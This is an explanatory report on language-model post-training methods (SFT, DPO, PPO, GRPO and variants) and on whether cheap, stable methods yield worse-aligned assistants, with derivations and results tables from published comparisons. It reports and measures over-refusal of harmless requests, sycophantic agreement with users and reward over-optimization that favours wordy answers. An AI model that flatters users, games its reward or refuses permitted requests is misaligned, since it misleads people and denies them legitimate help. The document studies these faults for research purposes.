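# Does stable, cheap post-training produce worse-aligned language models?

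## Post-training methods and what stable training means

In pretraining, a large language model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do to turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and calendar systems. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that same model, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

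Post-training methods differ in cost and in how easily a training run goes wrong. Some need only a fixed file of examples and a few hours. Others have the model write new answers throughout training, keep several large networks in memory at once, and occasionally fail outright. Developers have good reason to prefer the cheap, dependable methods, but it is less clear whether those methods also produce a worse assistant, meaning one that pads its answers, gives way when a user objects, or refuses harmful requests only in the first few words of its reply. The question is hard to answer partly because "stable" and "aligned" each have several meanings.

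### The usual sequence

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts, token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. Preference training follows. People, or another language model, compare two answers to the same prompt and label one chosen and the other rejected, and training moves the model toward the chosen kind. Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair also includes an answer to avoid. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. The grade can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on preference pairs to score answers, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code.

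The division between these stages has changed over time. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, preference training was done with reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the team used about 10,000 SFT examples, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then optimized the model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and used reinforcement learning only on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Many 2026 recipes add distillation, in which a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then distillation on answers the student wrote, then reinforcement learning against several kinds of reward. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a long distillation stage, a short run of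 direct preference optimization (DPO, explained below), and then reinforcement learning interleaved with more SFT. Because these recipes combine so many stages, an assistant's habits can rarely be traced to a single method, so the useful evidence on behavior comes mostly from experiments that change one stage and hold the rest fixed.

### The shared objective and its optimum

Most preference training, whatever the algorithm, aims at one mathematical target. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, normally the SFT model. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the objective is

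$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers that the policy writes. The right-hand term subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

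This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first of these terms, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

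So the optimal policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward of one is higher by 1. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=0.1$, it makes it about 22,000 times as likely. With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore almost always chooses the answer with the higher reward, even when the difference is small and the reward model has ranked the answers wrongly. This is the root cause of over-optimization, in which the reward score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

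### From the optimum to DPO

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum. Their starting point is the formula for the optimum, solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

They then bring in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about how judges choose between two answers. It makes the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ equal to $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel, and with them goes the part that nobody could compute. What remains is the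 probability of a human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the trainable policy, and let $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive when the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference model does. Fitting the policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

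$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Training a chatbot on preferences has turned into a classification problem: given two answers, predict which one the judge chose.

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning share the same optimum, so two assistants that reached it with the same preferences and the same $\beta$ would behave identically. Any difference between them in verbosity or sycophancy must come from ways in which practice departs from the derivation. Real judges may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A finite set of stored pairs covers very few of the answers that a model could give, and a separate reward model extrapolates to the rest differently from a policy trained on the pairs directly. Both methods may also fall short of the optimum in a run of ordinary length.

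### One training step of each method

Each SFT step uses a batch of prompts and answers. The model computes the probability of each answer token given everything before it, and the update raises those probabilities. Prompt tokens do not count toward the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not user questions. The step needs only one model in memory and generates no text. Few numerical problems arise if the learning rate, which scales each update, suits the data. Lambert gives a typical rate 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. SFT's weaknesses are that it treats every token of an answer as correct, including filler, and never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad.

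For each preference pair in a DPO step, the policy and the reference model both compute the log-probability of each answer, and the loss above uses these four values. The update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy currently ranks the pair. The weight is one half at the start of training, close to one for a pair in the wrong order, and close to zero once the margin is wide. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. Again, the step samples nothing. Training keeps two models in memory, although developers can run the reference model over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results, which according to Lambert halves peak memory. DPO's characteristic failure is likelihood displacement. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers,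 so it also falls when *both* answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability can go to answers that no judge has seen.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning method of the InstructGPT era, and a step of it involves much more machinery. Only prompts go in. The policy samples an answer to each, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score, which the algorithm credits to the last token. The reference model supplies its own probability for every token, from which the algorithm computes a KL penalty token by token. A value network, usually about as large as the policy, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the actual return and that prediction is the advantage $A_t$, a measure of how much better than expected the token turned out. The update then maximizes

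$$\min\!\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer. The clipping is a brake. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen 20% above what it was at sampling time. A second loss trains the value network to predict better.

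PPO therefore keeps four models in memory and trains two of them. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO on 13-billion-parameter models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and found that generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no gain and sometimes made the run collapse. When they raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512 to save time, training became severely unstable because, they concluded, the value network did not learn fast enough to give usable advantages. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, set value-based methods aside in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they found no general and scalable way to obtain a reliable value model.

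Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, has the policy sample a whole group of answers to each question, 64 in its experiments. A reward model scores them, and every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The method uses PPO's clipped update but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Training keeps the policy and the reference model in memory, plus a reward model when a program can't grade the outputs. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes also drop the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary.

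The drawback of this saving is that an average over $G$ samples is a noisy baseline. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the noise on the order of $1/\sqrt{G}$, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also has odd effects. If all 64 answers to a question are right, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal. If half are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1, and if only one is right, it gets about 8. Some researchers treat this extra weight on rare successes as a bias to remove, while Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard question may be the signal worth amplifying.

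Four related methods recur in the comparisons. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and uses no reference model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the margin between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, so a wider margin no longer always lowers the loss. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes $N$ answers, and the user receives the one that a reward model scores highest.

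### Four meanings of "stable"

Rafailov and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback "often unstable" and DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", and add that DPO needs no sampling and no significant tuning. The literature uses "stable" to mean several things. It can mean that training runs do not collapse, or that results barely change when only the random seed changes (the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements). It can also mean that the method works across a range of settings, such as the learning rate and $\beta$, or just that it is simple and needs little compute.

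The most careful definition comes from Zheng and colleagues, in December 2025. They call training stable when the training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. To monitor the internal state, they track entropy, which is how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and the gap between the probabilities that the training software computes and those from the separate software that generates the answers. This definition demands more than "no collapse", but it leaves out cost, seeds and tuning, which are better named separately. They also say that stable training improves the model "with a lower risk of unexpected behaviors". However, none of the quantities they propose to monitor would show whether an assistant flatters its users, so a run could meet every condition while training the model on a reward that favors flattery.

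In practice, a method can have one of these properties without the others. DPO clearly takes little compute. Ivison and colleagues trained a model with it in 9 hours, while PPO on the same dataset took three days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model. But DPO has been sensitive to settings. Lambert recalls that for months after the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, nobody released a clearly impressive DPO model, and that the breakthroughs that autumn all depended on finding a lower learning rate. Ivison and colleagues also tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ before settling on one of each. This tuning adds to the compute a method needs. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs, so the hours of one successful run are a poor measure of the total.

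Measuring stability by variation between random seeds gives yet another result. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran eight algorithms in one shared codebase on Qwen 2.5 models and tested them on grade-school math problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points across three seeds. The figure was 1.77 for KTO, which takes equally little compute, and 0.57 for a GRPO variant, which would be expected to be less stable because it samples during training. With 3 billion parameters, DPO's figure was 2.01, from only two seeds. These estimates are unreliable, since a separate batch of five DPO runs at the smaller size gave 2.27 instead of 0.61. Li also found that a software bug had made runs with supposedly different seeds identical, and suspects that it affects other published work. When a paper reports almost no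 variation between seeds, a bug like this may be the reason.

Collapse does not track cost either. CISPO, another GRPO variant in Li's comparison, scored 5% at the 1.5-billion size, where the starting model had scored 31% and the successful GRPO variant 58%. CISPO and the successful variant both sample answers during training, at a similar cost. Ivison and colleagues' final PPO setup was stable in the sense that it did not collapse, but it stayed within narrow limits: one pass over the prompts, one update per batch, small batches, and a $\beta$ that they retuned when they changed the reward model. Developers might be tempted to go outside those limits, because the larger-batch setup, once repaired, cut training from 60 hours to 12 and lowered average performance by only 0.6 points. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their training was steadiest when it updated only on fresh answers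 from the current policy, and reusing a batch for several updates made it faster but less stable.

### What might explain a difference in behavior

If models trained with the cheap methods turn out to be more verbose or more sycophantic, the simplest explanation is that the algorithm causes it. For instance, DPO's loss constrains only a difference of probabilities, and stored answers provide no feedback on the model's own mistakes; either could be the reason. If so, changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed should change the behavior.

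A rival explanation is that the data and the reward cause worse alignment. If judges prefer long and agreeable answers, any competent optimizer will train the model to produce them, and the choice of method affects only how closely the model follows those preferences. Ivison and colleagues lean toward this view for general performance, ranking the quality of the preference data first in importance and the algorithm second. Lambert goes further and considers the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

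Differences in alignment may also come from the amount of optimization rather than the choice of algorithm. The objective above trades reward against distance from the reference model, so two methods that stop at different distances will produce different assistants even if they are otherwise the same. Published comparisons seldom rule this out. Ivison and colleagues tuned each method separately and ended with $\beta=0.01$ and three passes over the data for DPO, and $\beta=0.05$ and one pass for PPO. Comparing the two best recipes is a fair test of which to use, but it does not hold the amount of optimization equal. If that amount explains the differences, models at the same KL divergence from the reference model should behave alike whichever algorithm produced them.

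The remaining possibility is that stability improves behavior, as the definition of Zheng and colleagues suggests, because models pick up strange habits during abrupt shifts in training. A natural test is to stabilize one algorithm and examine the assistant's behavior as well as its benchmark scores. These explanations are compatible. A flawed reward does more damage under heavier optimization, which a stable method allows.

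Testing any of them requires more than a single alignment score. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. That average includes a gain of 2.3 points on safety and a loss of 2.5 on truthfulness, so the better method depends on whether one is more worried about toxic output or false claims. Nearly all of the average safety gain comes from one of the five datasets. One of the two safety tests, XSTest, also combines over-refusal and compliance in one number, because it includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous and truly harmful ones.

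Scores based on a judge's overall impression can also rise while the model gets worse. When Ivison and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, was highest at the lowest value they tried. Accuracy on math problems fell markedly over the same range. Their reward model had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against it produced answers that GPT-4 chose more often. A judge that favors long, agreeable answers will count two of the suspected faults as merits, so length, agreement with the user and refusals each need to be measured separately.

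## How the methods compare on the same data

Several groups have compared algorithms while keeping the preference data fixed. Ivison and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2024. It used models of the Llama 2 generation, so it is mostly outdated as a guide to choosing a method. It is still relevant here because it compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, and a gap caused by the algorithm itself should appear on most of them.

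### Safety and truthfulness

Every run started from the same SFT model, and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used. Four of the datasets had 60,908 pairs each. The fifth had 20,465 and came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Before preference training, the SFT model scored 91.8 on safety and 56.6 on truthfulness. The scores afterwards were:

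| Preference data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO's average lead in safety comes from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where it is 12.1 points ahead of DPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods are within 0.7 points of each other, and the average over those four favors DPO by 0.2. Training on Chatbot Arena reduced safety under both methods, by 12 points with PPO and 24 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, both methods learned a bad preference, and DPO learned it more thoroughly. This may be because PPO's reward model captured the preference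 less sharply than DPO did, or because PPO's settings kept the policy closer to its starting point. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

DPO's lead in truthfulness is more consistent, appearing on four of the five datasets, but its size varies. The gap is 8 points on Nectar, and without Nectar the average lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.1. On UltraFeedback, which produced the best overall model under either algorithm, PPO is more truthful.

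Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO alone on 14 datasets, and safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1. That 35-point spread is almost three times the largest gap between the algorithms, but it has a similar origin. Models trained on two collections of Chatbot Arena votes scored 58.1 and 67.3, while those trained on the other 12 datasets scored between 89.5 and 93.1. With most data, neither the dataset nor the algorithm changed this safety score much, but both did when the data favored toxic answers. The datasets also ranged in size from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, so the labels were not the only difference between them.

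The prompts used to train PPO can affect results more than the choice between PPO and DPO. In a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on average when both used the same data. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead, but PPO's reported average is higher.) With a larger reward model, PPO's average rose to 65.8. Changing the prompts to include more math and coding then lowered it to 58.9, and truthfulness fell from 72.8 to 62.4. Testing only that last version would have made PPO look much worse than DPO.

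In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) covered more methods and measured compliance with harmful requests separately from over-refusal. They trained an SFT version of LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of about 9,700 ordinary preference pairs and 10,800 safety pairs. They also tested best-of-N sampling, using PPO's reward model to choose among 16 answers. Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer against a reference answer.

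The table below gives percentages on test sets from outside the training data, at a sampling temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Harmful requests come from BeaverTails and ordinary ones from AlpacaEval. Conciseness and factuality are the share of answers the judge rated at least as good as the reference. Proactivity is a similar rating of whether a refusal also explains the danger or offers a better alternative.

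| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Conciseness | Factuality | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1 | 1.4 | 48.7 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 45.3 | 1.5 | 33.5 | 62.6 | 20.2 |
| ORPO | 41.6 | 1.7 | 44.1 | 62.1 | 22.7 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 0.9 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 36.8 |
| PPO | 17.9 | 5.2 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 46.1 |
| DPO | 11.0 | 2.2 | 25.6 | 66.2 | 63.2 |

The SFT model's poor safety result is weak evidence against SFT, because that model was trained only on ordinary instructions, and only the later methods used the safety pairs. Among those later methods, the cheaper ones were not consistently less safe. DPO, which is cheaper than PPO, answered fewer of the first set of harmful requests. On a second set, DataAdvisor, the two were nearly equal, at 2.4% for DPO and 2.0% for PPO, but KTO and ORPO, which are also cheap, answered 34.3% and 45.8%. Janiak and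 colleagues suspect that ORPO generalizes poorly because its loss still contains an SFT term.

False refusals were rare for every method. The highest rate, PPO's 5.2%, dropped to 0.9% at a temperature of 0.1. However, AlpacaEval is a lenient test of over-refusal because it consists of everyday requests. Assistants are more likely to wrongly refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

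Janiak and colleagues report in an appendix that PPO's false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence went above 6, so they chose a KL penalty that kept it below that value. This observation is more informative than the rates themselves because the algorithm, data and reward model stayed the same and only the distance from the reference model changed. It is direct evidence that the amount of optimization can cause over-refusal. The paper describes no such limit for DPO, KTO or ORPO, so the table may compare a PPO model tuned to avoid false refusals with models that were not.

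When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, without PPO, the order of DPO and KTO reversed. On LLaMA, DPO had answered 11.0% of the BeaverTails requests and KTO 28.6%. On Qwen2, DPO answered 42.4% and KTO 16.9%. Because the ranking changed with the base model, the loss functions alone cannot explain it. The Qwen2 results need some caution because they include an SFT model that answered 0.4% of the harmful requests in one set and 83.4% in the other, which looks like an error.

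### Answer length and the reliability of the judge

The conciseness results come closest to supporting the suspicion that cheap methods produce worse-aligned models. DPO and KTO, which are both cheap, produced wordier models than SFT did. PPO was more concise than SFT on AlpacaEval and about the same on test questions similar to the training data (62.1% against SFT's 61.2%). But ORPO is also cheap and stayed fairly close to SFT on both sets, so low cost alone does not explain the wordiness of DPO and KTO.

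Janiak and colleagues found PPO's brevity surprising, because an earlier PPO model trained on the ordinary preference pairs alone had become clearly wordier. They suggest that the added safety pairs weakened the preference for length. Their best-of-16 result fits this only partly. It used the same reward model as PPO, yet its answers were less concise than a typical SFT answer (33.5% against 48.7%). So the reward model still scored wordy answers higher among those the SFT model wrote, and something else must have restrained PPO. The KL limit is an obvious candidate, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Choosing the best of $N$ samples moves the answer distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples, and a limit of 6 allowed PPO to move much further.

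The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. To check it, three annotators rated a sample of answers on the same criteria, as either at least as good as the reference or worse. They agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on whether harmful requests were answered, but only 63.2% of the time on conciseness, where chance agreement would be roughly 50%. The answers they rated came from four other language models, not from the models in the comparison. Other automatic judges agreed with each other no more often on conciseness. GPT-4o agreed with Llama 3.1 70B in about half of the cases, and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 35% to 40%.

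Random error in a judge tends to pull all methods toward the same score, so it probably didn't create the large gap between PPO's 56.1% and DPO's 25.6%. A systematic preference in the judge could have. The published results also conflict on the length of PPO's answers. One appendix table ranks PPO as the wordiest method at low temperature, while another table for the same setting ranks it among the most concise. Counting the tokens in each answer would settle this better than a judge can.

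Length also affects the scores that look favorable to DPO. The definition of factuality includes completeness, which gives longer answers an advantage, and the two wordiest trained models, DPO and KTO, also have the highest factuality. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the judge with a classifier that detects unsupported claims, on a summarization task, the methods scored almost the same (DPO 81.2%, KTO 80.5% and PPO 80.5%). Proactivity is also hard to separate from length, because a refusal that explains the danger and suggests an alternative is longer than a bare refusal. Janiak and colleagues link DPO's high proactivity to its long answers, which count as a fault when the request is an ordinary one.

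The combined scores for diversity, the remaining dimension, hardly differed. However, every kind of preference training except ORPO produced less varied responses than SFT when variety was measured by similarity of meaning.

### The choice of loss function

DPO has dozens of variants, and most of the papers that introduced them reported an improvement. Two large studies tested these claims under equal conditions. Since the variants take about the same amount of compute to run, the studies also show how much of an assistant's quality could depend on details of the loss.

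Li used 100 of about 240 training runs to compare 20 loss functions, including DPO, on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds for each loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at grade-school math problems, and Li tested accuracy on new problems of the same kind. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 11.5 points lower.

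"Not significantly better" is a weaker result than it may seem. Because 19 comparisons can produce false positives by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. ORPO averaged 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 missed that threshold. Li states that the design can detect differences of one point, which is hard to reconcile with missing a four-point lead. Also, 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value for all five seeds, a symptom of the seed bug. The study gives good reason to distrust claims of large improvements over DPO, but it does not establish that the variants are equal.

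SimPO's failure may have a simpler explanation than a bad loss function. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a margin five times $\beta$. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues got their best SimPO results on chat and summarization tasks with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 2. In their main chat experiments the margin was half of $\beta$, and SimPO was among the strongest losses. The tasks differ, so the comparison is not exact,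 but Li's only significant result could well be due to the choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses and put most of their effort into tuning. They started every run from an SFT model and, for nearly every loss, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and several learning rates. The experiments took 651 GPU-days. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the losses performed almost the same. Their win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, ranged from 87.2% to 92.6%, compared with 35.6% for SFT alone. The losses also showed no clear difference with a 3-billion-parameter chat model.

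At 7 and 8 billion parameters, the methods did differ, depending on whether their losses were pairwise or pointwise, a distinction earlier studies had seldom examined. Pairwise losses, which include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the scores of the two answers. Pointwise losses push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, the four pairwise losses reached win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the four pointwise losses reached 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, this one separated the win rates most strongly, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

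Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to how each loss treats a prompt's overall score level, since some prompts have high scores for all their answers and others have low ones. Training with a pointwise loss keeps adjusting these levels even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pairwise loss does not depend on the level, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. This helps only when the model has enough capacity to benefit and the task is hard enough that a pointwise loss does not also succeed. Because a pairwise loss does not depend on the overall level, it also allows likelihood displacement.

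Their study also shows how easy it is to mistake the effects of tuning and setup for a difference between algorithms. ORPO and a pointwise relative, ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summarization by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form, which mixes SFT and preference training, had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after the standard correction for length. With a separate SFT stage first, it reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%, so nearly all of the gap between DPO and the original ORPO came from the setup.

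Model size can be equally misleading. In Li's comparison, SFT ranked first at 3 billion parameters, with 18.4% of problems correct, and SimPO ranked last, with 6.9%. At 7 billion, SimPO ranked first with 85.8% and SFT last with 76.4%. Much of this reversal reflects how the models format their answers. The scoring program accepted only answers in a set format, and the untrained 3-billion model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% when the program also accepted correct numbers in other formats. At 7 billion, the lenient rule raises SFT's score by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lowers SimPO's by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, so a gap of more than nine points almost vanishes. The 7-billion runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion but lacked the resources to check at 7 billion.

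Neither study measured sycophancy or refusals. Li tested mathematics and general benchmarks, and found that the 19.3-point spread between methods on the training task shrank to about half a point on harder math problems and on common-sense questions. Gorbatovski and colleagues used automatic judges and math problems. Li's data were unlikely to teach a model to flatter users, because they contained only solutions to math problems. Two losses that give equal accuracy on such data might still have different effects when the data favor agreeable answers.

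*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that moving from imitating chosen answers to contrasting them with rejected ones affects sycophancy much more than the choice of contrastive loss. In its experiment, SFT on the chosen answers of a preference dataset raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO on the full pairs. Six contrastive losses all matched or exceeded DPO's increase.

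### Comparisons that include GRPO

GRPO and its variants dominate recent work on reasoning models but are rare in comparisons of behavior. Li tested three of them, including GSPO and CISPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, the most successful of the three beat DPO by 8.9 points on the math problems it trained on. GSPO, which clips at the level of whole answers, did not improve on the starting model at 0.5 billion parameters and trailed DPO at 1.5 billion. CISPO collapsed at both sizes, and its clipping limit applied to 73% to 85% of its updates.

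Li ran all three variants with the same learning rate, no KL penalty and four sampled answers per question, compared with 64 in DeepSeekMath, and did not tune them individually. The failures show that these methods can be sensitive to settings, but they are weak evidence of how GSPO or CISPO would perform after proper tuning. Li did not run reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the reversal between those sizes involves only SFT and offline methods.

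Two papers from 2026 compare GRPO with other methods on measures closer to behavior. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tests how faithfully models follow a supplied text, including when the text contradicts what they learned in pretraining. DPO brought the models close to the maximum score on data like its training data, and SFT gave a moderate gain. Five versions of GRPO raised the score by only 0.004 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated two of these versions with four seeds, the estimated gains shrank and their confidence intervals included zero.

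DPO's apparent win is hard to attribute to the method alone, because the training signals differed. Basic GRPO was rewarded for correct answers, and its answer accuracy score rose from 0.442 to 0.563 on the smaller model, while DPO's pairs taught faithfulness directly. But a version of GRPO trained on conflicting texts gained only 0.008, so the reward is not the whole explanation. The paper's conclusion is limited to cases where the starting model rarely writes the answer that the text supports. In those cases, GRPO has few such answers to reinforce because it learns only from what the model samples, while DPO's stored pairs can supply them.

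The other paper, *BiasGRPO* (2026), trained models with DPO, PPO and GRPO to give less socially biased answers. It links training stability to behavior more explicitly than the other comparisons do. PPO's reward curve was jagged, GRPO's rose more smoothly, and the GRPO model's sample answers were generally the least biased. DPO's curve flattened early, which *BiasGRPO* interprets as a sign of weaker generalization.

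This last inference is doubtful. The DPO curve shows the margin between the log-probabilities of two stored answers, while the other curves show the reward of new answers, and according to the paper the scales are not comparable. Since DPO's updates shrink as the margin widens, a successful run would also be expected to plateau. The result for GRPO and PPO is more interesting because the smoother method also gave better answers. But it comes from one kind of behavior, and the two algorithms differ in more than smoothness. None of these experiments compares GRPO with PPO and DPO on length, agreement and refusals together.

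### Other sources of a gap

Unequal tuning is the hardest confound to remove. Ivison and colleagues searched for good settings for both PPO and DPO, but only on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The large gaps they found, in safety on Chatbot Arena and in truthfulness on Nectar, were on datasets they had not used in the search. On the two datasets they had used, the algorithms' safety scores differed by 0.6 and 0.1 points. The large gaps may therefore reflect how well settings carry over to new data, rather than a tendency toward unsafe answers. That sensitivity to settings would still matter to a developer. The best $\beta$ for DPO does vary between setups, from 0.003 to 0.05 across the four that Gorbatovski and colleagues used.

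Few comparisons repeat their training runs. Ivison and colleagues report one score for each dataset and method, and Janiak and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling the test questions. Resampling shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions, but not whether a second training run would give the same model. An average over 11 benchmarks, like the one Ivison and colleagues use, should vary less between seeds than the single math test in Li's DPO runs, but a lead of 0.7 points is still hard to interpret without repeated runs. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Li, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but all at one model size, so even that many runs cannot show whether the results reverse at another size.

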